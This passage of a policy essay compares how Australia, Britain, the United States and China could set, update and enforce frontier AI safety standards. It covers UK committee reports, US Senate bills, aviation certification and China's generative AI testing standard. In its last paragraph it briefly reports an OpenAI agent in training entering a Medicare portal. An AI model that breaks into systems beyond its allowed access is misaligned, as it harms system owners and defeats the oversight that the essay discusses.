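Keeping the standards current depends mostly on who may revise them. The announcement gives the regulator an enforcement role and mentions the institute's expertise "as global standards evolve", but names no body to set the standards. If the detailed requirements were in the Act, each change would need a vote in both houses. The usual alternative is a legislative instrument, which a minister or an agency makes under powers in an Act. Either house can strike it down if a member gives notice within 15 sitting days after the government presents it. The instrument is already in force during that period, so an urgent change to a test could take effect without the wait that normally applies to changes in Ofcom's codes.

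Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, an instrument that adopts an outside document, such as a technical standard, normally adopts only the version that exists at the time. It can adopt later editions only if the parent Act allows this. Without that permission, an instrument that required developers to follow the institute's testing protocol would hold them to the 2027 edition even after the institute had replaced it.

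Australia's Parliament could copy the arrangement it already uses for online safety. Industry associations draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, an independent official, either registers them or writes binding standards herself. In 2023 she rejected two draft codes because they did too little about child abuse material, and her own standards took effect about a year and a half later, in December 2024. That delay matters because the threat of an official standard, like that of Europe's common specifications, is useful only if the standard can arrive quickly.

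A sensible division would have ministers, who answer to Parliament, set the limits on acceptable risk and let the regulator change test methods on the institute's advice. The regulator and the institute would both need qualified people. Prins Ralston, who runs the Australian Computer Society, asked after the announcement, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society wants the law to set capability requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents.

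### Testing without powers in Britain

Britain has had skilled testers since 2023 but no frontier AI law for them to support. The AI Security Institute examines models that developers choose to share. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praise this work but point out that goodwill does not guarantee that developers will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act when the institute thinks a model is less safe than they do.

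Three parliamentary committees questioned the arrangement in the autumn of 2026. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" to cover the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

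The human rights committee's plan is much broader than a frontier AI law. It would classify AI systems by their potential effects, place stricter duties on riskier ones and require organisations to tell people when AI significantly affects them, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. An independent regulator could impose penalties. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, argued that a wait-and-see approach to a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late. His point about delay is fair, but one statute for hiring software, hospitals and frontier models would take longer to draft than a narrow one. Working out the detailed standards can then cause further delay, as it has with Europe's late product standards.

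The business committee's report of 18 November is narrower and more specific about who should do what. The committee asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would provide technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, stop a release and suspend a service.

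A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A developer that gave its model the ability to operate laboratory software, for example, would have to assess it again. The change would not trigger a review of the standard, so somebody would still have to notice that the two-group comparison no longer measured the danger.

The committee wants the regulator to be separate from the institute. Engineers may speak more freely to researchers than to officials who can fine their employer, and the institute's staff can concentrate on science. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. But if the institute passes its findings to the regulator, companies will treat it as part of the regulator, and if it doesn't, the regulator will have to repeat the tests. The law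 should therefore specify which findings the institute must share, and give it a right of access that does not depend on companies' consent.

Access is a harder problem for Britain than for California because most of the strongest models come from companies in the United States and China. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it has little power over a company that publishes weights from abroad. For this reason, the committee is especially worried about Chinese open-weight models.

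### The prime minister's response

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". The day before, the institute's directors had warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They added that they remained "highly uncertain", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

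Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for it:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
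- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. It would then set standards in practice, but they would have no legal effect until a government adopted them. In the meantime, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, but made neither compulsory.

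The four aims are close to what the business committee wants, but a compact between governments could take years to become domestic law. G20 agreements also depend on consensus, and President Trump wrote in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. The committee says that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. Britain could pass its own law and still offer it as a model for the compact. Passing the law would probably give Britain more influence, because other countries could see how developers had responded to it.

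### An American accord and two bills

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

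A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. But it would have to show that a broken promise about AI safety had misled customers in a way that mattered to them. If a company promised only to hire an auditor, with no agreed standard for the audit, even a superficial audit could fulfill the promise.

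Two bipartisan Senate bills offer more, in very different ways. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

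The department would design the tests and could change them without a vote in Congress. In the invented case, it could run the two-group comparison one year and replace it the next, and a developer could not substitute its own virologists. The bill would ban deployment only if the developer did not take part, and it sets no result that a model must achieve. Instead, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent regulation within 360 days, and the programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Leaving out a required result makes sense if nobody yet knows what a good result looks like, but the bill would then compel companies to provide evidence of danger without giving officials a clear power to act on it.

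The VET AI Act, from the Democrat John Hickenlooper and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for checking AI systems, both by companies themselves and by outside auditors. The institute would update them periodically, and compliance would be voluntary. The guidelines might still help, because the accord, Illinois's audits and California's designated auditors lack a common method. Insurers and large customers could ask for audits that follow the guidelines, and a later law could make such audits compulsory.

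Both bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January. The draft House bill offers a third design, in which a federal body would license independent verification organizations and those organizations would choose many of the tests. Australia's announced plan combines a regulator, compulsory evaluation and a duty to respond when the standards change, which none of the three bills would do.

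### What developers have asked for

Some of the largest developers want more regulation than Congress has offered. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory testing and a power to block unsafe releases, modeled on aviation.

Aviation regulators have several ways to keep a strict standard up to date. An American airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design against published rules. The FAA describes accepted ways to show compliance, but a manufacturer may propose another. If an aircraft has a new feature that the rules do not cover, the agency writes special conditions for that design. When it discovers a dangerous fault in aircraft already flying, it can issue a directive that their operators must follow, immediately if necessary.

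Special conditions would suit AI particularly well. If a model could run laboratory software and no existing test covered that ability, a regulator could add a requirement for that model before release without rewriting the whole standard. The regulator would need to publish its reasons so that the next developer knew what to expect.

But aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the companies it oversees. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing's staff did so for the 737 MAX, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful one piece of its flight-control software had become. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the rest, but an AI regulator could not recall every copy of a model whose weights were public.

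In November Amodei published a longer list of principles for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the principles include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. Managing the pace has no obvious equivalent in aviation, where the FAA certifies each aircraft but does not decide how quickly the industry should advance.

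OpenAI called in September for compulsory national rules that depend on what a model can do. This would meet Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models. However, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and a developer that chooses the test has some control over the answer. Legislators could use compute to decide which models must be tested, let the regulator add smaller models that look suspicious, and use the results to decide which duties follow.

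### Who gains from strict rules

The chairman of the FTC and others object that such rules would benefit the companies asking for them, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over much greater revenue. If the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $65 billion would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance, while a rival with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The argument is an old one in economics, and critics also made it in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license powerful models.

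Incumbents can also gain from the content of a standard. If their engineers help write the tests, the tests are likely to fit methods those companies already use. A requirement to control access to a model after release could be easy to meet for a company that sells access through its own servers and impossible for one that publishes its weights.

Legislators can exempt small companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it. The exemption works well for most start-ups, but it doesn't help a company that has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders. Such a company would benefit more if a government institute tested every frontier model at its own expense, because the company would then pay for little more than its engineers' time.

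Supporters of regulation also reply that a company's motives do not determine whether a rule is good. A developer that fears losing ground to less careful rivals, as Anthropic does, can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and also expect to profit from it. That is true, but it supports compulsory standards in general, not any particular rule. Legislators should be most suspicious when an incumbent proposes a detailed requirement that only it and a few others already meet. They could reduce the risk of favoring incumbents by giving smaller companies, open-weight developers and independent researchers seats on the bodies that draft the tests.

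### A voluntary standard with force in China

China's security standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally voluntary. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, while compulsory standards use "GB" alone. A national technical committee on cybersecurity wrote the standard, building on a document it had issued in February 2024. The standard took effect in November 2025.

The standard gets its force from separate regulations. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees this process. Under the 2024 document, providers were to assess themselves against each of its clauses and submit the results when they registered. A company that ignores the standard may not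 break any law, but it will struggle to launch its service.

The 2024 version, which contains the 95% refusal test that Hadfield and Clark describe, lists 31 kinds of risk, including content that threatens state power, discrimination and breaches of business ethics. Providers must also build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable.

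In theory a provider may depart from a recommended standard, but it must persuade officials before it can launch publicly, unlike a British employer who departs from an approved code. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials were questioning models directly, and that one company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation. The company had to ask competitors what might have gone wrong, and the process took months.

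The standard's test questions can change much faster than its text. Chinese law normally requires a review of each national standard within five years, the same interval as in America's Clean Air Act. But the 2024 document recommends that providers update their test questions at least once a month, so the pass mark can stay fixed while the questions change. Officials can also add new topics to their own tests without amending any text. This makes the system very adaptable but leaves companies unsure what they have to satisfy. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty and keep most of the speed by publishing the categories it tests and giving written reasons when a model fails, while keeping the questions secret.

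Most of the 31 risks concern a model's output to the public, and most of the tests measure its answers to questions. Those tests would not show whether an agent could break into a computer system. The regulations also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was still in training, so a review at launch would have come too late to stop it.
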